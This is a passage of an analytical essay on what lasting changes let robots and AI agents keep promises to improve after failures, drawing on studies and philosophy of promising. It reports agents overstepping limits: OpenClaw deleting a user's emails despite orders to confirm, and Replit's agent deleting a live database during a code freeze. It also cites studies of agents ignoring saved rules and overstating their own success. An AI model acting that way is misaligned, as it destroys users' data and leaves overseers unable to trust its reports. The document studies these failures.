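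In the Air Canada case, Rivers asked whether the chatbot's information was inaccurate and whether the airline had been careless. He didn't find that anybody had made a promise, so the ruling doesn't show that a company is bound by its chatbot's promises, although GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* reported it that way. A printed leaflet with the same mistake could have led to the same result. The damages were meant to put Moffatt where they would have been without the wrong information, whereas a court enforcing a promise normally tries to give people what they were promised. The two sums happen to be much the same here.

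A promise of improvement would be hard to fit into this test. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt was wrong when given because it contradicted the airline's existing policy. "I'll do better next time" isn't false in that way, unless the listener reasonably takes it to mean that somebody has fixed the fault. A chatbot that said "this problem is now fixed" when it wasn't would be much closer to Moffatt's case.

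The closest thing to a promise of improvement in the case came from a person, an Air Canada representative who wrote to Moffatt in February 2023. The representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Rivers mentioned this among the facts but didn't decide whether it committed the airline to anything.

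## What changes in a system after a failure

A promise to do better can come true only by luck unless the system or its surroundings change in a way that lasts until the task comes up again. If Air Canada updated its chatbot, as its representative suggested to Moffatt, the update would still be there the next time a passenger asked about fares.

Most of the recent evidence is about language models, the programs behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models that can use software to do things such as run commands or delete email. A model's output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. A lesson from a failure can therefore be recorded in the text, in the weights, or outside the model, for example in the permissions a user has granted. Robots can also record lessons in a few other places, such as a map.

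### A new session with the same model

A chatbot may apologize when a user corrects it, but unless the developer has given it a memory, its next conversation starts with the same weights and none of the earlier text. The chatbot loses the correction and can't tell whether it is repeating a mistake, and only the developer can change this.

An unchanged model can fail a task and pass it on the next try, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. The small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of the tasks in a typical attempt, but 85% at least once in 32 attempts. Its promise to do better could therefore come true without any change in the model, as could the promise of the robot with a steady error rate.

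*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports a test in which agents retried 185 tasks they had previously failed. Without a stored lesson, they solved only 9.7% of the tasks on all of the next three attempts.

### The current conversation

Within one conversation, a correction carries over. Each time the model replies, the software sends it the conversation so far, including the user's complaint and any error messages, so the correction influences the next answer. The user can add a correction, but the software controls whether it stays in the conversation. The model can check that the correction is still there by quoting it, but quoting it doesn't show that the model will act on it.

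*When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors that agents made within the same task. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Overall, 63.5% of the later recoveries took no more steps than the earlier one, compared with 79.4% when the errors were of the same type.

But each of these pairs contains a second error. An agent that had said "I won't do that again" after the first error would have broken that promise whenever the second was of the same type, however quickly it recovered. The figures don't count errors the agents avoided because of what had already happened. Some types of error may also be easy to fix, which would make the agents look as if they had learned.

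The record of a failure can make the same failure more likely to happen again. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models often repeat a command that has just failed. The error message in the conversation makes a repeat less likely, but the failed command is there too, and models tend to repeat what they have already written. This tendency outweighed the effect of the error message by a median of 7 to 1. The proposed remedy is to keep the diagnosis in the conversation and have the software stop the model from writing the same command again.

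Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether failures in a conversation make a model more careful. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and kept every earlier job and result in the conversation. Several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more jobs and earned more. But at the ninth job every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. For some of the models, experience changed their willingness to take jobs much more than it changed their forecasts.

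An agent can also lose a correction before the conversation ends. When the text gets too long, many agents replace the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out the correction, the agent carries on without it, and the user may not notice.

### A rule in a memory file

This may be what happened to Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta. In February 2026 she was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email and had told it to confirm before acting. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent failed during compaction, while handling a large inbox.

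Yue had to shut down every process on the computer to stop the agent. She then asked whether it remembered her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* gives its reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent said it had written the incident into its memory as a hard rule to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. It added, "I'm sorry. It won't happen again."

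Assuming that the agent really saved the rule, this is a lasting change, and more than the warehouse robot ever had behind its promise. But several things still have to go right before the rule protects Yue's inbox:

1. The agent has to write the rule down correctly.
2. When a later session starts, the software has to load the file or pick out the right entry.
3. The model has to recognise that the rule applies to the task.
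4. The model has to keep following it until the task is finished.

The agent can check the first step, and usually the second, by reading the entry back. It can't check the last two in advance. The rule stays until it is edited or deleted, which the user or the agent can do.

Coding agents rely heavily on instruction files. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model the file's contents right after its opening instructions, with a note that the contents override any default behaviour. But according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the files have no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed them. A missed rule may therefore go unnoticed.

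Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often a past correction changes what an agent does later. They collected corrections that people had given coding agents, such as telling them to clean up temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 new tasks to which the corrections applied, with 29 checks on whether the models followed them. The tasks never mentioned the corrections, and the test groups differed in how the agent could find out about them.

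| What the agent had | Share of checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory system that looked up relevant past cases | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus a program that checked the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Even when given all the rules, the agents violated nearly half of the corrections. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the job. Checking the agents' work helped, but selecting only the relevant rules didn't, so the length of the list wasn't causing the failures.

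Zhou and colleagues also built a system, TellOnce, that turns corrections into rules with checks, and compared it with other kinds of memory. Simulated users corrected the agents during practice tasks, then the researchers froze the memory and set new tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went against the users' preferences in every check with no memory, in 93.0% of checks with ordinary memory and in 39.2% with TellOnce. The researchers were testing their own system, so another team might find a smaller gain. The result with ordinary memory matters more here because it suggests that an agent can store a correction and still behave almost exactly as before.

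Rules that developers write for their own projects work somewhat better. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such rules with the code that agents then produced in 268 real projects. Across the 2,053 instructions they could check automatically, agents followed an instruction 59.8% of the time it applied, on average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

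Given this split, a user who has just heard an agent promise to follow a new rule can learn much more from checking once whether it does than from the promise. If the proportions held exactly and the agent followed the rule on one occasion picked at random, the chance that it always follows that rule would be about nine in ten, because 54.4 is 91% of 59.8. The real chance is probably lower, because Voria and colleagues could check a quarter of the instructions on only one piece of work, which makes "always" and "never" look more common than they are.

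The 59.8% is rough for other reasons too. The researchers used a language model to write the checking programs, and only 71.3% of the programs they sampled correctly tested the intended instruction. Many of the faulty programs were too strict and others were too lenient, so the errors push the figure both up and down. The researchers also left out instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as to run a particular tool or to ask before deleting. The instructions they tested were general project rules, mostly not added after a failure, and an agent might be more or less likely to follow a rule that was.

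An agent can also follow a written lesson and fail because the lesson is wrong. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, storing lessons raised the share of earlier mistakes that agents avoided on all three later occasions from 9.7% to 18.9%. Even with stored lessons, more than four in five of the mistakes came back at least once. In a 500-task run described in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent that added lessons to a playbook as it worked failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure. A program judged the resemblance by comparing descriptions of the errors, so the share depends on how similar two failures had to be to count.

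*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a lesson that made an agent worse. The agent had to fetch long lists from a service that returns them one page at a time, and it followed a rule, drawn from earlier attempts, to keep going until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service's default was 5. The first page held five items, so the agent stopped and missed the rest, on a task it had passed before it had any lessons. The system had ranked the rule highly because many attempts had led to it, which showed only that the rule was common. After the researchers reworded the rule by hand, the agent's score on the hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0.

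A written lesson can also become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* explains that an instruction to print progress messages in a certain way may only describe how the code looked at the time, but it still reads as a command after the code has changed.

Correcting a memory can also go wrong. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then saw that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room, but its notes still listed the substance in the pot, and after later updates the room was wrong again. If the agent had said "I've corrected my notes" after the first update, the claim would have been half true then and false after the later updates.

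*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that agree with a user's mistaken claim and save it in their notes. Correcting the notes reduced later failures more than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of correction cut the failure rate among agents running on OpenClaw from 36.5% to 30.9%, even though about three quarters of the saved claims remained. Telling an agent off and getting an apology may therefore do less to prevent later failures than editing its notes.

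In one respect, Yue's case is a little better than these averages suggest. A rule in a file that the software reloads each time does address the cause, if OpenClaw lost her instruction in a summary. But the new rule is much the same as the instruction the agent had already broken, and the studies of corrections and project rules found that agents follow written rules roughly half to two thirds of the time. That rate is far too low to support the promise "It won't happen again."

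### A limit outside the model

The other well-known incident ended with a different kind of change. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that Lemkin, in a post about the deletion, also complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes".

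Replit's AI coding agent apologised at length after deleting a company's database. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes it as admitting, "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and Geeks Around Globe reports that the company then separated the databases the agent uses while building software from the live ones. After that change, an agent that ignored a code freeze could do much less harm, even if it had learned nothing.

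An outside limit puts a separate program between the agent and its actions. When the agent asks to delete a database or send an email, the program checks the request against a list of what is allowed, then carries it out, refuses it or asks a person to confirm. The user or the company running the agent controls the list, and the limit lasts until one of them changes it. The agent can often check that the limit is in place by reading its permissions or by seeing the program refuse a harmless test request.

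Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, put a program between coding agents and a mock service, and it blocked every forbidden request. Agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 steps. Without the program, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

Outside limits fail differently from memory files. They cover only the actions that somebody thought of, so an agent that can't delete an email may still be able to move it somewhere the user will never look. A person who has to confirm each action may start clicking "yes" without reading. The limits also block an action when it would be right, and a user who gets tired of this may remove them. Still, if Yue's email account had required her to confirm every deletion, her emails would have survived even if compaction had erased her whole conversation.

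The program that checked the agents' work in Zhou and colleagues' experiment falls between a written rule and an outside limit. It can send work back or block an action, but some of its checks depend on a language model's judgement, and it stops after a set number of revision attempts.

### Retraining and replacement

A developer can also change the model itself. The developer collects examples of the failure, trains the model further on better answers or builds a new one, tests the result and releases it. The change reaches every user and lasts until the next version. Users can't make this change or stop it. The model can't inspect it either, because its weights aren't text that it can read. It can report an update only if someone has put that information in its training data or instructions. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, people readily believed a false message that the model had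 been updated.

A new version can also lose abilities that the old one had. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares older and newer versions of the same models to find negative flips, questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model answered "blue whale" before an update and "howler monkey" after it.

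In Sheng and Lu's tests on one set of programming problems, each of five updates turned 10 to 17 correct solutions into wrong ones. The old versions had solved 43 to 125 of these problems, so every update broke at least 8% of the correct solutions. On a second set, every update broke at least 5.7%. Sheng and Lu also looked for ways to predict which answers an update would break, but found none that worked for every kind of task. They tested only fairly small models, with one answer per question and without the step-by-step reasoning that current leading models use, so the rates for the biggest systems could be quite different.

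An update can break answers that used to be right, so "the new version fixes that" is a harder promise to keep than it sounds. The developer can check the fault a user complained about by asking the same question in many different ways. It's much harder to check everything the user didn't complain about, and fixing the old mistake won't console a user who runs into a new one. Sheng and Lu counted answers that updates broke but did not follow faults that a developer had deliberately fixed, so their numbers don't measure how often a fixed fault comes back.

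Training a model on its own mistakes can also make its predictions about itself out of date. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained models on records of the models' own behaviour to see whether they would get better at predicting it. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

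### Recalibration, maps and new skills in robots

Some lasting changes to a robot are physical. If a warehouse robot misreads serial numbers because its camera has shifted, a technician can show it a card with known markings, compare the camera's readings with the card, and store the difference as a correction. Some robots can do this themselves. The correction lasts until a knock, heat, or wear moves the camera again, and it doesn't help if the camera wasn't the cause. The robot in Esterwood and Robert's review that blamed its uncalibrated sensors could have been calibrated this way.

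Unlike a language model with a new memory rule, a recalibrated robot can test its repair before it says anything. It can read the card again and check whether the numbers are now right. That doesn't prove that it will read every box correctly, since a real box may be dirty or badly lit, but it does show that the repair worked on the part at fault.

A robot that keeps driving towards a blocked corridor needs a corrected map. An operator can mark the corridor as closed, or the robot's mapping software can do it after the sensors detect the obstacle several times. The correction stays accurate until the building changes. It goes wrong if the software records a parked trolley as a permanent wall. It also goes wrong if the other robots keep the old map, because the next one to arrive makes the same mistake. The robot can check the map as it drives past.

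Learning a new skill is closer to retraining. A person may guide the robot's arm through a better grip, or the robot may practise many times, and a training program then adjusts the controller. The robot can check the result with trial runs. But a grip that works better on heavy boxes may work worse on soft ones, just as an updated model can get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

Researchers have measured very little of what changes in a system after a failure. The closest measure is the error recurrence rate in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in a simulator. The rate measures how often an agent repeats a mistake that its earlier experience should have let it avoid. It doesn't penalize an agent for going to the wrong object of the right type, because the agent may have confused two similar objects without forgetting anything. Running a similar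 test on real robots before and after a recalibration or map correction would show which promises of improvement they can keep.

### How well models predict their own success

A system that promises to do better can have really changed and still misjudge how well it will do. Researchers test for this by asking a model to estimate its chance of success on each of many tasks, then comparing the average estimate with the share of tasks it gets right.

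Models usually overestimate how often their fixes work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models try to fix 100 software faults, then asked fresh copies of the same models to judge the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of its fixes would work, but only 35% did. The predicted and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the models to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the fix was right, reduced the gap by up to 15 percentage points.

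Newer models differ in how accurately they judge their own work. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 points on two sets of tasks, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored their own programming work about 20 points too high on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually scored its work too low, often by more than 10 points. But on one project, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed they had scored around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

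Open research problems are probably the hardest case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9.

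The system estimated that it had at least a 75% chance of solving each of 17 problems, and it solved 4 of them (23.5%). It solved 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). Its forecasts therefore predicted poorly how many problems it would solve, but fairly well which ones. A system like this would have better grounds for promising to point out the tasks it is least sure of than for promising to get the next one right.

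"I'll do better" compares the next attempt with the last one, and a model that overestimates its performance on every task by 15 points could still be right that it has improved at this one. The researchers in these studies didn't ask a model to forecast its own improvement after a correction and then check the forecast. The closest evidence comes from Barkan and colleagues' experiment, in which some models lowered their forecasts only a little after repeated failures. This suggests that they wouldn't judge a change in their own ability very well either.

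Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their performance. They asked 12 models how often they would, for example, give up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed a model the exact test questions, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent that says "I'll ask before deleting anything" is making this kind of prediction, so its statement is weak evidence of what it will do unless a recorded rule or a limit backs it up.

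### The strongest promise each change could support

The promises in the table use invented figures and assume that the change has been made. If the system can't make or check the change, the promise has to come from someone who can.

| What changes | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What the system can check | Strongest promise it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | It doesn't | Nothing | No promise to improve |
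| The current conversation | The user, and the software that shortens long conversations | Until the conversation ends or a summary leaves the correction out | Whether the correction is still in the text | "For the rest of this conversation, I'll try to show you the plan first" |
| A written memory or instruction file | Anyone who can edit the file, often including the agent | Until somebody edits it or it goes out of date | Whether the rule is there, but not whether it will follow it | "I've saved this rule, and I'll read it at the start of each session" |
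| A written rule with an automatic check | The user or the company that runs the agent | As long as both the rule and the check stay in place | Whether its work passes the check | "If my work breaks this rule, the check should catch it before you get it" |
| A limit outside the model | The user or the company that runs the agent | Until one of them changes it | Whether the program refuses a test request | "I can't delete an email until you approve it" |
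| Retraining or replacement | The developer | Until the next version | Very little, unless it runs tests | From the developer: "The new version makes this mistake in 2% of our tests, down from 8%" |
| Recalibration of a robot | A technician, or the robot's own routine | Until a knock, heat or wear moves the part | Whether it reads a known marking correctly | "I'll check my camera against the test card before every shift" |
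| A corrected map | An operator, or the robot's mapping software | Until the building changes | Whether the map matches what it senses on the way | "I'll go round the closed corridor" |
| A newly learned skill | Whoever trains the robot | Until further training or wear | How often it succeeds in trial runs | "I should pick up about nine in ten boxes of this kind" |

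## Whether a system can honestly promise what it cannot guarantee

A robot that has learned a better grip will still drop some boxes, and an agent that has saved a rule may still break it. Neither can guarantee that its next attempt will succeed, so it may seem dishonest for either to promise that it will do better. The argument goes like this:

1. An honest promise requires the speaker to intend the act and to believe that it can perform it.
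2. A speaker that can neither determine nor reliably predict its own performance lacks that belief.
3. After a failure, present robots and AI systems can neither determine nor reliably predict their own performance.
4. So when they promise to improve, their promises are not honest.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### How much the speaker has to believe

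The belief in premise 1 is modest, since a smoker can believe that she is able to quit while expecting not to. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić (2012) argues that a promise is sincere only if the speaker believes that she *will* do what she promises. "I promise to come" and "I will come, I promise" make the same promise, but the second contains the assertion "I will come", which nobody can sincerely make without believing it.

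Beddor, in *Moorean Promises*, sets the bar higher still, arguing that people should promise only what they know they will do. He points out that it is absurd to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will." This is absurd even if the speaker intends to walk the dog. An author can sensibly say that he intends to finish his revisions by Friday but doesn't know whether he will, but if he promises to finish by Friday and adds the same remark, he seems to take the promise back.

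Beddor also notes that anyone who hears a promise can ask "How do you know?" A soldier who promises to be home by Christmas can't reasonably reply that he never claimed to know it. The same question is worth asking about a machine's promise, and neither the warehouse robot nor the people who wrote its script can answer it.

People also have trouble honestly promising what they cannot guarantee. Marušić describes a smoker who tells her family that she won't smoke any more, though she has read that people who quit for good often need eight to ten attempts and has no reason to think she is different. If she believes the statistics, she is insincere, but if she believes she will succeed, she seems irrational, because a doctor who knew everything about her case would expect her to fail.

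Marušić's solution, in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), is that when it is up to us whether to do something, our reasons for doing it help settle whether we can rationally believe we will. He explained this to Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, with the example of a marathon that assigns places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and an 80% chance of running if she gets one. She can only predict the draw, but running is up to her, so she should decide to run and treat the 20% risk that she won't as a sign of how hard she will have to train. Treating it as a forecast would come close to what Sartre called bad faith, a denial of her own freedom. Marušić adds that ignoring the odds completely would be stupid.

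He keeps the requirement of belief, and even strengthens it, but denies that the belief has to rest on a prediction. This is little help to a robot that misreads an 8 as a 3. Like the runner waiting for the draw, it can't settle the outcome by deciding, since no decision would make its camera sharper. Summer Yue's email agent is a harder case. If it remembered her instruction and violated it, as it claimed, nothing outside the agent stopped it from asking. Its failure would then be more like lighting a cigarette than losing a lottery.

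A smoker's decision to quit affects what she does afterwards, such as throwing away her cigarettes and asking for a table in the non-smoking section. Some of the agents in Zhou and colleagues' tests repeated a rule in their plans and then didn't follow it, so writing the plan did not settle what they did. Marušić's argument for looking past the statistics applies to speakers whose decisions determine their later actions. Unless someone shows that an agent's stated resolve governs its later behaviour, its failure rate is a forecast of how often it will fail again.

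Beddor doesn't think even people have this permission. He imagines someone offering you a million dollars to assert that it will rain tomorrow. The money is an excellent reason to say so, but it isn't evidence that it will rain. Similarly, the good that quitting would do is a reason to promise to quit, but the promise is still defective. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) describe a case where the reason to promise is overwhelming, because a child in a burning building will jump only if you promise to catch her. They think you may promise this whatever the odds of catching her. The guide robot in Robinette and colleagues' virtual fire might have had a similar excuse if its exit had been the only safe one, but another was about as close. Such an excuse justifies a promise, but a justified promise isn't necessarily honest.

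### Speakers without intentions

Premise 1 also requires an intention, and on Searle's account a scripted robot has none, so its line isn't even an insincere promise. Liberman gives an example of a person in the same position. A visitor who speaks no English relies on a faulty translation manual and says "I promise to buy this", thinking she is asking the price. She hasn't promised anything. The robot's line is likewise neither honest nor dishonest, so the argument's conclusion is then true, but it is no criticism of the robot.

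Liberman holds that someone who fails to keep an invalid promise owes the hearer nothing, not even an explanation. But if the company is the promisor, premise 1 applies to the company's intentions and beliefs. Premises 2 and 3 fit a company much less well, because it can test and repair its machine, and so can do much to determine and predict how the machine will perform. The company therefore has less excuse for promising an improvement it hasn't made.

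Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is a more open question. If it does, or has something that works in much the same way, its forecasts of its own success would be a good sign of what it believes. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too optimistic about their own software fixes. Such a model would predict its performance badly and still believe that it will succeed, whereas premise 2 implies that it lacks this belief.

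### Promising under uncertainty

Premise 2 is more plausible if it means that a speaker that can't determine or predict its performance has no good grounds for believing it will succeed. A promise made on poor grounds is irresponsible, but the speaker may honestly expect to keep it. Even this version is too strict if it rules out every promise whose outcome is uncertain, since people can reasonably promise to be at the theatre by seven when their arrival depends on the trains.

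Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, examines when it is acceptable to make a promise one can't guarantee to keep, with campaign promises as her main example. She sets four conditions. The promised act and the means to it must be morally permissible, the promise must not deceive, the speaker must be firmly committed to keeping it, and the speaker must have a realistic view of their own abilities. That view can be realistic without being perfect. For example, a teacher who marked ten papers yesterday can promise to mark ten today, even if it is raining and she has never noticed that rain makes her lose focus, but she can't promise to mark a hundred.

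For Liberman, doubt about outside events is unproblematic, so a politician can commit herself fully to a bill that others may vote down. Doubt about one's own strength of will is a problem. If a runner promises her running partner that they will finish a marathon together, but thinks there is a significant chance that she will give up when she gets tired, then either she isn't firmly committed and the promise is in bad faith, or she is committed but unrealistic about herself.

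A model's unpredictable errors are hard to classify as internal or external, because they are neither failures of will nor outside events like a late train. When a model chooses its words partly at random, the chance event happens within the ability it is promising to use. On Liberman's view, as Beddor summarises it, serious doubts about one's own capacities also count as internal. For a model that speaks for itself, then, the errors seem to be internal, and if they are frequent, its promise is unrealistic.

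For the company that runs the model, the errors look more like outside events, because the model is one of its tools, but that doesn't excuse the company. D'Cruz and Kalef imagine a friend who promises to pick you up from the station at five in a car that often won't start. The car isn't part of his will, but you could fairly blame him for promising, since he knew about the car. Beddor makes a similar judgement about a man who promises his mother that he will arrive by five, though he knows his airline's flights are often late. Liberman requires that the speaker blamelessly believe she will be able to do what she promises, which would probably rule out the friend's promise whether or not the car counts as an outside event.

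The size of the risk and what the speaker knows about it therefore seem to matter more than where the risk comes from. Premise 2 is also ambiguous, because individual errors can be unpredictable even when their overall rate is known. A courier firm can't predict which parcel will be late tomorrow, but it may know that about one in a hundred will be. A machine can be in the same position. If someone has measured that it gets one box in a hundred wrong, at random, it has good grounds for promising that the next box will be right. It has weaker grounds for promising ten right boxes in a row, which it will manage about 90% of the time, and bad grounds for promising a hundred, which it will manage about 37% of the time.

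### Promising to try

A speaker who can't promise a result may promise to try, but Marušić thinks this is often objectionable. In the interview with Marshall, he imagines someone saying "I promise to try to be faithful to you" to the person they love. Promising only to try makes sense when something might prevent you from succeeding, such as a late train. Nothing can prevent a person from being faithful, so the hedge presents a choice as a matter of luck. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), he argues that such a promise is always wrong when the matter is entirely up to the speaker, and that it sometimes puts an undue burden on the hearer.

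D'Cruz and Kalef defend promising to try. In one of their examples, a girl begs her mother, an Olympic luger, to promise to win gold, and the mother promises only to try. She is fully committed, but she can't control how well the others race, and she doesn't want to break a promise to a child. D'Cruz and Kalef argue that a speaker who says "I'll try" warns the hearer of a real chance of failure, so that the hearer can make other plans. The risk can also come from within the speaker. A woman who is about to learn that a friend has broken her favourite teapot can't promise not to be furious, because she doesn't directly control her anger. A model's errors are quite similar, since they come from within it but it doesn't choose them.

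D'Cruz and Kalef disapprove of some promises to try. They describe a car salesman who takes a small deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Holding a car is easy, so his words suggest an obstacle that doesn't exist. A company can do the same thing through its software. An email agent's promise to try to ask before deleting anything may be accurate, because the agent might well fail. But the company could have a separate program block every deletion that the user hasn't approved. If the company instead lets the agent promise to try, it is hiding a choice, and the user has to keep checking the inbox.

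It is also unclear what a machine would be committing itself to. Even between people, a promise to try may not really be about trying. In an example from *Promising to try* (Pruss 2020), you promise to try to call someone tomorrow and then call them by accident. You haven't tried, but it would be silly to think that you now have to call again on purpose, because the other person wanted a call and has had one.

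One of Pareek and colleagues' participants assumed that the machine was already doing its best. If so, a promise to try adds something only if the machine has something extra to do, such as reading the serial number twice. The machine could then promise the second reading itself, which is easier to check because a robot's log records whether it read the number twice. D'Cruz and Kalef point out that it is very hard to know whether someone has tried their utmost, which gives a person who promised to do so an easy excuse.

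### Which systems have grounds for a promise

Premise 3 covers all present systems, and they differ too much for it to be true of them all. Much depends on whether a system has undergone a lasting change. D'Cruz and Kalef take a similar view of people. They think someone who promises to wait for a lover going to war, knowing that most people who make this promise break it, is irresponsible unless she has a plan that sets her apart or other evidence that she will do better than most. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that our evidence often supports the belief that we will succeed where we have failed before. For a machine, a repair can play the role that the plan plays for the person who promises to wait.

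The table compares five speakers who might fail.

| Speaker | Grounds for expecting success | What the speaker can responsibly promise |
|---|---|---|
| A smoker who promises to quit | Weak, unless something is different this time | Disputed: Marušić allows "I'll quit", while D'Cruz and Kalef would want a plan or special evidence first |
| A surgeon who promises to try to save an injured hand | Results of similar operations | To do everything she can, but not that the hand will recover |
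| A courier firm that promises next-day delivery | Its record on thousands of parcels | Next-day delivery, with a refund for the few that are late |
| A robot with a recalibrated gripper | Trial picks after the repair | Fewer dropped boxes |
| A chatbot with no memory | None that outlasts the conversation | Nothing about the next conversation |

Suppose the robot dropped 12 boxes in 200 before a technician recalibrated its gripper and 2 in 200 afterwards. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. The firm that runs the robot can promise fewer dropped boxes and cite these figures as evidence, even though it expects the robot to drop about one box in a hundred.

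The chatbot may be much more likely to succeed than the smoker, but it is in a worse position to promise improvement. By promising, the smoker gives herself a new reason not to smoke, because smoking would now let somebody down. Liberman borrows David Owens's term "prophylactic promise" for a promise that makes the promised act more likely in this way. A chatbot without memory loses its promise when the conversation ends, so the promise can't affect what it does later.

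The promise might make the model more careful for the rest of the conversation. Researchers could test this by deleting the promise from half of the conversations and comparing the errors that follow.

Agents that save written rules fall between the chatbot and the robot. The agents in Voria and colleagues' study followed their projects' rules about 60% of the time. Marušić says that if a train has a 66% chance of being on time, anyone who flatly believes it will be on time is going against the evidence, even though it probably will be. By that standard, "It won't happen again" is unfounded if it rests only on a rule in a file. But if a separate program blocks every unapproved deletion, the agent's next attempt to delete an email is quite predictable, and premise 3 is false.

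### Lies, indifference, carelessness and honest mistakes

A promise to improve can turn out to be false for different reasons, and one is that the speaker was lying. Marsili's *Lying by promising* gives the standard definition of lying as stating something you believe to be false and intending the hearer to believe it. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps picking the wrong boxes, and a manager at the manufacturer has it say "I'll do better next time". If the manager knows that nobody will repair the robot and wants customers to think otherwise, the manager is lying. Marsili notes that several philosophers have criticized the requirement that the speaker intend to deceive, because people also tell bald-faced lies or lie under coercion. If the critics are right, the manager may be lying even without expecting any customer to believe the robot.

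Perhaps the manager approved the sentence because customers like it, and doesn't know whether anyone will repair the robot and hasn't asked. Such a manager is indifferent to the truth rather than lying. A liar has to keep track of the facts to hide them, but this manager would have approved the sentence whatever the facts were.

A careless manager wants the robot's promise to be true, but she approves it after hearing an engineer mention a fix, without checking that the fix was made. If the engineers did fix the robot and test it properly, but a new part wore out early, the promise was an honest mistake, and the customer has no reason to trust the manager's word less. The customer hears the same promise from the robot in all of these cases.

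The researchers who scripted the warehouse experiments knew when the robot would fail again, so its promises come closest to being lies that they told for the sake of an experiment. A chatbot's promises are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters prefer apologies that end with an assurance. Nobody chose the words "I'll be more careful in future", and nothing in the training compared them with what the chatbot did afterwards. The chatbot will then tend to give the assurance whether or not anything is going to change. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth behaves the same way, but the chatbot may not be able to care about it at all, so it is more natural to attribute the indifference to the developer.

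A company that hasn't noticed its chatbot making these promises has at most been careless. If it learns that the promises are empty and leaves them in because users find them soothing, it is indifferent or worse. The company could test how much the promises depend on whether the chatbot can keep them by running the same conversations with its memory on and off and counting how often it promises to do better. If the two counts are the same, users can't learn anything from the promise about whether the correction will last.

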